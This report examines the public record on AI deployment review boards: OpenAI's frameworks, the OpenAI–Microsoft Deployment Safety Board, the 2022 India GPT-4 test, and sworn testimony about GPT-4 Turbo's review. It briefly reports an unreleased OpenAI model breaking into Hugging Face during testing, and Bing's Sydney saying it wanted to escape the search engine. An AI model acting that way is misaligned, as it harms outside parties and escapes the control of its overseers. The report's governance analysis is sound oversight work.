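# Deployment review boards at frontier AI developers: what the public record shows

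## What is a deployment review board, and what counts as evidence about one?

A deployment review board is a committee, or a single named officer, whose approval an AI company says it needs before it releases a new model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have set up such bodies under various names. OpenAI formed a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with its partner Microsoft. It also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of directors, which oversees major releases, and a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of staff, which reads the safety evidence and makes recommendations. SAG falls outside the definition because OpenAI can release a model against its advice, but it works most directly with the evidence. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee, approves deployment decisions together with the chief executive.

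Reviewers at both companies work from a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what must be in place before the company proceeds. Each framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework covers only very large harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

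### From training to release

Review can start while a model is still in training. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in preparation, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. A pause like this shows that somebody at the company intervened, but not which body did or whether any board asked for it.

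Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, with warning levels set in advance, on every model the framework covers. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, the framework treats the score as a lower bound. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to SAG, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

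In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had run additional evaluations and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

For a model over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists how the harm could occur and pairs each way with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or limiting access to vetted customers. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. SAG reads both reports and may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

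In the framework, OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards, and little new stress-testing, beyond what it already has. It also wants SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with severe risks. For many releases, the review probably consists of checking that an earlier argument still applies to the new model.

SAG's recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The sign-off is the recorded act of accepting the evidence and letting the release proceed. Leadership can also decide without SAG, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework's express terms. Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and EU law, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might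 invalidate that reasoning. The SSC can demand reports and review decisions before or after they are made, and the full board can reverse them.

The next step is external deployment, which means making the model available to customers or the public. OpenAI publishes a system card with the deployment, reporting the model's safety tests and safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises that the information it publishes for major deployments will include the reasoning behind the decision, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The system card is a public summary and may not contain the same information as the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports that SAG works from.

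Companies usually deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff or systems, between training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, gives this period its own heading, with alignment tests and close monitoring as the main precautions. A board that meets only before a release can miss problems that arise earlier. For example, in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as relayed by Constantin, it had underestimated what the model could do.

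The written rules also cover less here. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for an earlier checkpoint, with structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These were initial guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

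Anthropic follows a different sequence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, requires the chief executive and the RSO to approve a Risk Report, an assessment of catastrophic risk that covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. A release that brings a significant jump in capability requires a separate published analysis. The RSO also approves relevant deployment decisions separately, so a Risk Report and a release may be approved months apart.

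### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"The safety board approved it" can combine claims about whether the board exists, what its written rules allow it to do, whether it met and decided on this model, and how closely it examined the model. Confirming one of these claims does little to confirm the others.

In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), for example, OpenAI named the SSC's four members and gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. It also stated that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, a model OpenAI was then releasing. This is enough to establish that the committee existed and what its power was, as OpenAI described it, though it is less clear from the wording whether the committee could delay a release without the rest of the board. The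 only evidence that the committee reviewed o1 is OpenAI's own statement, and there is no indication of how long the members had, what they asked for, or whether they sent anything back. Company leadership briefs the committee, so its members depend in part on the people they oversee, though OpenAI also promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams.

Scrutiny depth is how far reviewers examine, question and test the evidence before approving a model. It is the hardest of these things to establish, and it does not follow from formal power. A committee can approve a model after a half-hour briefing even if it has a veto. Advisory groups with no veto can still find a flaw that delays a launch for a month.

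### What each kind of evidence can prove

The best evidence about a deployment review board depends on the question. Policies and charters are the best evidence of what a board may do, because they define its powers. They are nearly useless for establishing whether the board met or how closely it examined deployments. For those questions, internal records are best, followed by sworn testimony, then accounts from named staff, and then anonymous accounts and company statements. Outside reviews can rank almost anywhere in this order, depending on what the reviewers got to see.

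The main weakness of a policy is that the company that wrote it can change it, so it matters which version was in force on the day of a decision. In August 2026, when Astra was possibly at the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building. The other problem is loose wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, found it clearer than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

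Internal records, such as minutes, emails and safety reports with reviewers' comments, date from the time of the decision, before lawsuits or reputation became the main concern. They can show what reviewers asked and what answers they got. Some should exist if the companies follow their own rules. OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Under Anthropic's policy, internal feedback on a Risk Report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees with formal powers over the company's governance. Outsiders mostly see such records when a court case or a journalist makes them public, and then only in part. A litigant exhibits the email that helps its case, but the reply that puts it in context may remain unpublished.

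Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can press them on details. In May 2026 a court heard the video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. This account comes from *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...* (Dupré, 2026), which relies on other press coverage. Her testimony is strong evidence that the conversation took place, but weaker evidence of what the lawyers had advised, for which the lawyers or their emails would be better sources. The oath also does not correct for memory fading over several years, or for any bias Murati may have because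 she now runs another AI company.

Staff who speak publicly are not under oath, but they put their names to what they say, so readers can judge how much they were in a position to know. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed an open letter to the SSC and SAG, among others, as the bodies with oversight responsibility for safety. The letter is decent evidence that insiders considered these bodies responsible, but it does not establish how they had handled any release. The three also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, insider accounts will become scarcer. The researchers have an obvious stake in the dispute. OpenAI defended the dismissals and alleged a breach of trust, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged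 "breach of trust"*.

Readers of anonymous accounts have to rely on the reporter's judgement of who the source is and what they saw. Often the company denies the story and the matter stops there. Even a major newspaper's report can be hard to verify from outside the company. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The two sides may partly be describing the same reorganisation in different words.

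A company's own statements come from people who know what happened but also choose what to publish. System cards and blog posts are reasonable evidence that a test took place or that a committee was briefed, but poor evidence that the briefing was thorough, because a company has little reason to say that it wasn't. Statements that embarrass the company, such as Pachocki's admission about the missing monitoring, deserve more weight.

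Outside reviewers don't have that motive, but they often lack access. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. An outsider can check whether a promised document has been published, but that doesn't show whether SAG had an unpublished version. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its compliance with the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The review looks at procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so it can confirm that a step took place but doesn't judge how well anyone did it. The policy also provides for outside experts to assess the reasoning in a Risk Report, which would come much closer to testing the depth of scrutiny. Anthropic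 must obtain such an assessment only when a report covers an especially capable model and has significant redactions, or when the LTBT asks for one.

### The four bodies compared

The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from October 2026. The two exceptions appear to be Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist whom OpenAI named chair of the SSC in 2024.

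| Body | Who sits | Whom it answers to | Role in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | OpenAI and Microsoft, jointly | The two companies | Approves: reviews models before release |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | OpenAI directors; four as of September 2024 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Oversees; can delay, along with the full board |
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | OpenAI staff, whom leadership appoints for one-year terms | The chief executive or a designee | Advises; cannot block |
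| Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | One Anthropic employee | Shares Risk Report decisions with the board and the LTBT | Approves, together with the chief executive |

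## What was the OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, and what went past it in 2022?

The DSB is the oldest of the four bodies and the only one that two companies shared. Under a partnership that began in 2019, OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built those models into products such as the Bing search engine. Either company could therefore release the same model to the public, and a review inside OpenAI alone would not have covered Microsoft's releases.

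### What the companies wrote about the board

In October 2023, both companies described the board in statements for the British government, which had asked about their safety practices ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Microsoft (2023) wrote in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* that the two set up the board's processes in 2021 because they anticipated a need for a thorough safety review before release, well before any law required one. Microsoft wrote this two years later for an audience it wanted to impress, so the stated motive deserves some scepticism. The date is harder to dismiss, and it matters for the India test because a Microsoft spokesman later gave a different impression of when the board began.

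The board had to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft needed approval to put such a model from OpenAI into Bing, and OpenAI needed approval to offer the same model to its own customers. The board did not review training, so OpenAI could train a model of any size without its approval. Microsoft wrote that the review came before a model's first release "or downstream deployment", which seems to include later use in products.

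The companies set the thresholds together, but neither gave them when describing the board, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which models needed approval. GPT-4 certainly did, since OpenAI called it the "first eligible deployment". Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4, so the others were presumably reviewed between GPT-4 and October 2023. If OpenAI's description is right, nothing the companies deployed before GPT-4 was over the threshold, apparently not even ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. The board had therefore probably never ruled on a model when Microsoft began its test in India.

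For each review, staff prepared files, which Microsoft calls "artefacts", recording how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and on OpenAI's experience with its own systems. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where the companies thought them appropriate. Part of the review was finding out what the model could do. According to OpenAI, the board also explicitly considered whether a model was misaligned.

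Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product, where it could test filters and other safeguards in place. According to its account of the Bing chatbot launch, testers at both companies attacked the underlying model, and a Microsoft team then attacked the chatbot itself over several rounds before a limited preview. Microsoft built new measures against harmful content, unsupported answers and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. It also filtered content and limited how many messages a user could exchange with Bing in one session. These precautions were reasonable, but they tell an outsider little about the joint board, because Microsoft did not explain which results the board saw or how it interpreted them.

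In describing the board, neither company named a member or chair, or gave a number of seats or a voting rule. Microsoft named its president, Brad Smith, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, as co-chairs of its own Responsible AI Council, but that is a different body, and there is no good reason to assume either man sat on the joint board.

The missing voting rule is probably the most serious of these gaps. If each company had a veto, OpenAI's reviewers could have kept GPT-4 out of Bing. If a majority was enough, their power to do so depended on how the companies divided the seats. The board may also have had trouble enforcing its decisions. By October 2023, OpenAI was sharing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models with Microsoft and no other outside company. If it was already doing so in 2022, Microsoft could run GPT-4 without technical help from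 OpenAI, and the board relied on Microsoft to choose to comply.

These statements also don't show how long the board lasted. Both companies expected it to change, and OpenAI planned to use lessons from the GPT-4 review in designing its Preparedness Framework. In an update for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) named the SSC as the body overseeing major releases. The update is weak evidence on whether the SSC took over the DSB's work on OpenAI's side or OpenAI added it as another layer while the joint board continued.

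### The test in India

The main account of the India test comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long investigation of Altman, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the memos amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). However, Sutskever and Amodei compiled the memos to make a case against Altman, and both went on to found rival companies.

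Farrow and Marantz reported that in 2022, before OpenAI had announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India who did not know which model they were talking to. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of their article by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

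OpenAI's reasons for objecting are less clear. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI was concerned that the model behaved inconsistently. The warning was probably about the main Bing launch in February 2023, not the earlier test in India, so it doesn't confirm the later story, but it makes it more believable that OpenAI staff objected to that test.

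For years it was hard to establish which model Microsoft had used in India, partly because the company had long been testing chatbots there. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". The chatbot was code-named Sydney, and Microsoft kept the name when it moved to newer technology. Sydney became notorious in February 2023 after telling a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had reported hostile replies months before the public launch. That complaint could have been about GPT-4 or an older model with the same name.

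The next month, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). The acknowledged use of the model therefore began in early February 2023, but the confirmation does not show what Microsoft had been testing before then.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the *New York Times*, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing being tested in India contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of this through a series of reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. He also complained that the board and OpenAI's other safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

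Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, which is weaker evidence than if he had sat on the board or read its records. He was also campaigning at the time for stronger whistleblower protections at AI companies. But he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, at the risk of losing equity worth about $1.7 million. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have repeated an inaccurate account.

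Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, telling the newspaper that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, defended the company's safety record in general terms, but her published reply did not address India.

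Microsoft has since dropped the central part of that denial. According to Madhyamam, the company confirmed after *The New Yorker* published its investigation that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's report is the only source for the timing of this admission. Microsoft confirmed only which model it ran, not that the test needed the board's approval or lacked it. Shaw may have made an honest mistake in 2024, given the earlier chatbot tests in India, but his answer about the model was still wrong.

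Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with what the companies had written eight months earlier. Microsoft dated the joint board's processes to 2021, and OpenAI wrote that the DSB itself had reviewed GPT-4. Perhaps the board changed its name or membership in 2023 and Shaw was being precise. But if the predecessor was a much looser arrangement, Microsoft could argue that no binding approval rule existed in 2022. That defence is weak because the companies took credit in their 2023 statements for having the process in place early.

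Microsoft could also argue that a small test is different from a release. It listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing because a limited trial can reveal problems before they affect everyone. This argument has some merit, since a few strange conversations in one country are less harmful than the same conversations worldwide. But the people in the trial were members of the public, and Microsoft itself described the board as reviewing models before their first release. If a company can avoid review by keeping the first group of users small, the approval requirement has little force.

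#### How OpenAI's directors found out

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors from 2018 to 2023, learned of the India test informally after a board meeting, according to Madhyamam's summary. Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored". Hilton and Kokotajlo had both signed the same 2024 open letter, so they are probably not fully independent witnesses.

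The important question is whether Altman knew about the deployment when the directors met. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear about it at the time. If Altman was still unaware, he had nothing to disclose. But OpenAI had advised against the test, so somebody there knew about the plan, and whoever told McCauley knew that it had gone ahead. The best evidence would be the email or message in which Altman first learned of the deployment. Without that, his silence could reflect concealment, poor internal communication, or a view that the test was too minor to raise.

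McCauley testified about the directors' wider relationship with Altman in 2026, in a video deposition that lawyers played at the trial of Musk's suit. She said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them, and that he had resisted their oversight. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, didn't mention India in its coverage of this testimony. The testimony is good evidence of how the directors felt when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, but only indirect evidence about any one incident.

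#### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team on preparing for highly capable AI, testified in person at the same trial in May 2026. She thought the model used in the India test did not itself pose a great risk. This is the most useful sworn evidence on how dangerous the episode was, because Musk's lawyers called her and would have gained more from testimony that Microsoft had exposed the public to serious danger. Campbell was not neutral about OpenAI either, since she and 11 other former employees had filed a brief in the case in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

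OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 also suggest that the model posed little danger. Before the public launch, outside specialists checked whether it could help people make weapons or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. They found that it could shorten some research on dangerous weapons by several hours, but that access to it was not enough by itself to make one. It could explain some software flaws when the program was short, but it was poor at turning those flaws into working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found early versions ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI did not make clear which of these results existed when Microsoft started in India. If the tests came later, Microsoft was lucky that the model turned out to be fairly weak, and the lack of danger is little evidence of good judgement at the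 time.

These tests concerned very large harms. They are less relevant to a chatbot that insults or manipulates its users, which the reports from India seem to have described. The public launch in February 2023, which went badly, is more informative about that sort of harm.

Much of Campbell's testimony was about OpenAI's broader direction. She said that during her years there, the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. She had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In late 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she left because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, but said OpenAI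 did not necessarily need it to achieve its mission. Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI's commitment to safety weakened after 2022, but it doesn't help explain what the DSB did about India, when the earlier directors were still in place.

#### Where the process failed

The India test looks mainly like a case of Microsoft bypassing the board. Kokotajlo and *The New Yorker* both reported this, and Microsoft's admission about GPT-4 removed the main reason to doubt them. The evidence that the board's own judgement failed is weaker. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout, and Shaw said a predecessor of the board reviewed and approved the first release in early 2023. They could be describing the same decision. If the board read the reports from India and approved the launch anyway, it either thought Microsoft had fixed the problem or was willing to accept it. Sydney's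 behaviour in February suggests approving the launch was a mistake, though one with fairly minor consequences.

OpenAI's directors were also badly informed, whoever was responsible. A director who hears about an unapproved deployment in a chance conversation can do little to supervise it. But it was Microsoft that had gone ahead without approval, and even fully informed directors might have had no remedy short of a dispute with the company that supplied OpenAI's computing power.

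### The GPT-4 features without approval

In the other episode, reported by Farrow and Marantz in *The New Yorker*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that features of the forthcoming GPT-4 had safety approval. Helen Toner, a director who specialises in AI policy, asked for the documents and found that some of the features, including fine-tuning and the use of GPT-4 as a personal assistant, had no approval.

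Fine-tuning lets customers train a model further on their own examples, which can weaken the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A personal assistant can act for its user, for instance by sending messages, so its errors have effects outside the conversation. A reviewer could reasonably think GPT-4 was safe as a chatbot and still want more evidence before allowing either.

The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey told a similar story in an earlier book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

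The two accounts are fairly consistent. If the committee had approved one of three enhancements, two were left, and *The New Yorker* names two features that lacked approval. They may well be the same two, though the magazine's wording doesn't rule out others. "Winter 2022" could mean early or late 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so directors are more likely to have been discussing its features in December 2022 than in January 2022, and a December meeting would fit both accounts.

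The two accounts agree, but they may not be independent. Only a few people attended the meeting, and Toner is the obvious source for what she asked for and found, so both accounts may come from her or from directors she confided in. Toner helped to dismiss Altman in 2023 and has an interest in showing that the directors had good reason. Still, she reportedly checked the claim against documents, which are much more reliable than memory or suspicion. Those documents could also show how many features there were and what the reviewers had decided about each.

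They could also show what "not approved" meant. The board might have refused the two features, asked for more tests, or not yet reached them, or nobody might have submitted them. Altman's statement would be wrong in every case, but how wrong depends on which it was. An executive who reports a refusal as an approval has almost certainly misled the directors on purpose. If staff had told Altman that approval was a formality due within days, carelessness is a plausible explanation. He might also have thought that approval of the basic model covered everything built on it.

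Some critics would find carelessness hard to believe after the later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which Murati testified about. The similarity is a fair reason to take Toner's account more seriously, but it cannot show what Altman knew in 2022, because the Turbo conversation involved a different model, a different listener and a claim about legal advice.

OpenAI published its own description of the GPT-4 review in October 2023, a few weeks before the directors dismissed Altman. It said it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review and would use them in its new safety framework. It did not say what the lessons were or mention the features or the test in India, so a reader would have thought the safety board's first case had gone smoothly.

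The failure here was probably in what directors were told, and the DSB looks fairly good by comparison. It had apparently approved one feature and not the other two, which is some evidence that its members did not approve everything OpenAI put in front of them. That evidence would be much stronger if the DSB had examined the two features and refused them. The allegation also doesn't require a bypass, in which customers would have got to use the features before the DSB agreed, because Toner's discovery concerned the approvals themselves.

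McCauley heard about the India test by chance in an informal conversation, and Toner found the missing approvals because she asked for the paperwork, which another director might not have done. The DSB's decisions seem to have reached OpenAI's directors mostly through Altman and other executives, whose releases the DSB was reviewing. If the DSB had sent its decisions directly to the directors, Toner could have corrected Altman during the meeting. This would have helped less in India, because the DSB had no decision to send until someone told it about the test.

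## What did witnesses say under oath about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo?

The fullest sworn evidence about the DSB concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. It comes from Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest early backer. He claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), and wanted Altman and Brockman removed from leadership. These claims did not require the jury to decide whether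 a particular model had gone through safety review.

Safety review came up partly because of what Altman had proposed to Musk before OpenAI existed. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested a "Safety Board" that would be the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first two members. A month later he wrote that the bylaws would require the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The passages The Verge quotes from the articles of incorporation contain no such rule, but the emails gave Musk's lawyers a basis for arguing that a chief executive who avoided safety review was departing from OpenAI's founding purpose.

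The lawyers also raised the subject for a simpler reason, to show that Altman was dishonest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to limit how far they went into AI's dangers. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Her warning may help explain why the testimony covers in some detail what Altman said about the review but includes almost nothing about what the reviewers found.

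### Murati's account

The jury watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from DSB review. She said she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and found a "misalignment" between what the two men were telling her. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

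Peters doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's 2023 memo about Altman contains the same story with the same people, and OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him.

Murati took part in both conversations, so her testimony is first-hand on what each man told her but second-hand on what the legal department had advised.

"Misalignment" is a mild word that could describe a misunderstanding. Given the DSB's capability threshold, it was reasonable to ask a lawyer whether a cheaper version of GPT-4 needed its own approval. Altman might have heard an informal remark that it didn't and repeated it as a formal decision. He might also have spoken to someone other than Kwon. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever did not remember Kwon's title. If Kwon had already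 changed jobs, his disagreement with Altman would be weaker evidence that the legal department disagreed too.

Murati's reading is still more likely. She worked closely with Altman, checked with the obvious person, and came to believe that what Altman had told her was untrue. Her complaint also predates Musk's 2024 lawsuit and her own AI company. Sutskever had it in writing before the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, so she did not come up with it for the trial.

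### Sutskever's memo

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from 1 October 2025, explains how the allegation reached OpenAI's directors. At least one of the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo) asked Sutskever, who was then also a director, to collect screenshots supporting his concerns about Altman. He sent all three a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and included a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

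Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, challenged that section fairly effectively. Sutskever agreed that all its screenshots came from Murati, and said he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, though he had thought at the time that he knew. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

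Murati and Sutskever therefore count as one source on this episode. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* noted that *The New Yorker* had covered the allegation before she testified. But Farrow and Marantz, who wrote the *New Yorker* article, had Sutskever's memos, so it probably doesn't add an independent witness either.

The screenshots could be much stronger evidence than Sutskever's opinion of them. Messages written in 2023 don't depend on anyone's memory of events, and their exact wording could show whether Altman claimed to have formal clearance or was passing on an impression. If the screenshots include Kwon's replies, they would also fill the main gap in Murati's testimony.

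Sutskever had reasons to favor either side. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. By the time of the deposition he had his own AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. His admissions about GPT-4 Turbo are believable mainly because they make his own memo look careless.

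### Did the DSB review the model?

Murati's testimony is the best evidence that GPT-4 Turbo underwent a safety review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without one, Piedmont Exedra reported. Molo's contention is not evidence, and it conflicts with the testimony of Murati, a witness on whom Musk's side relied.

McCauley's deposition, which lawyers played on 7 May, is more confusing. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board before a launch in India. That seems to merge two episodes, because the India test took place in 2022 and used the original GPT-4. Either McCauley or the reporter could have mixed them up. McCauley was not part of the conversation between Altman and Murati, and she had received Sutskever's memo, so her knowledge of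 the GPT-4 Turbo dispute probably also came originally from Murati.

It is also not entirely clear from Murati's statement whether the review came before the launch. It very probably did, because she said she had the model reviewed to be safe, which would make little sense after the launch. It is unknown whether the DSB approved GPT-4 Turbo as it stood, demanded changes or reviewed it only briefly.

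The episode is more useful as evidence of how models reached the DSB. Murati was senior enough to question Altman's claim and had the judgement to call Kwon. If she had believed Altman, the model might well have been released without review, and nothing in the testimony suggests that the DSB would have noticed and asked to review it. A board that relies on executives to submit models is in a weak position when the chief executive says a review is unnecessary.

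### Could the directors rely on management?

McCauley told the court that OpenAI's nonprofit structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, she blamed Altman's behaviour for "repeated crisis events" and said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun "copying" his dishonesty. She also described growing doubts about whether the directors had meaningful oversight of the for-profit business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

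Toner similarly testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the directors' existing ones, which included deceit, resistance to oversight and Altman's "manipulation" of board processes (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

A third former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her account alone would not be persuasive, but it is consistent with what Toner and McCauley said about not being kept informed.

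The three witnesses know first-hand what management told the directors and whether the directors still believed it. Toner and McCauley are therefore much stronger witnesses on the India test and the unapproved GPT-4 features, which they discovered themselves, than on GPT-4 Turbo.

#### The link to Altman's dismissal

On 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that removed Altman as chief executive and put Murati in charge. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples at the time, which allowed years of speculation about whether he had hidden something dangerous.

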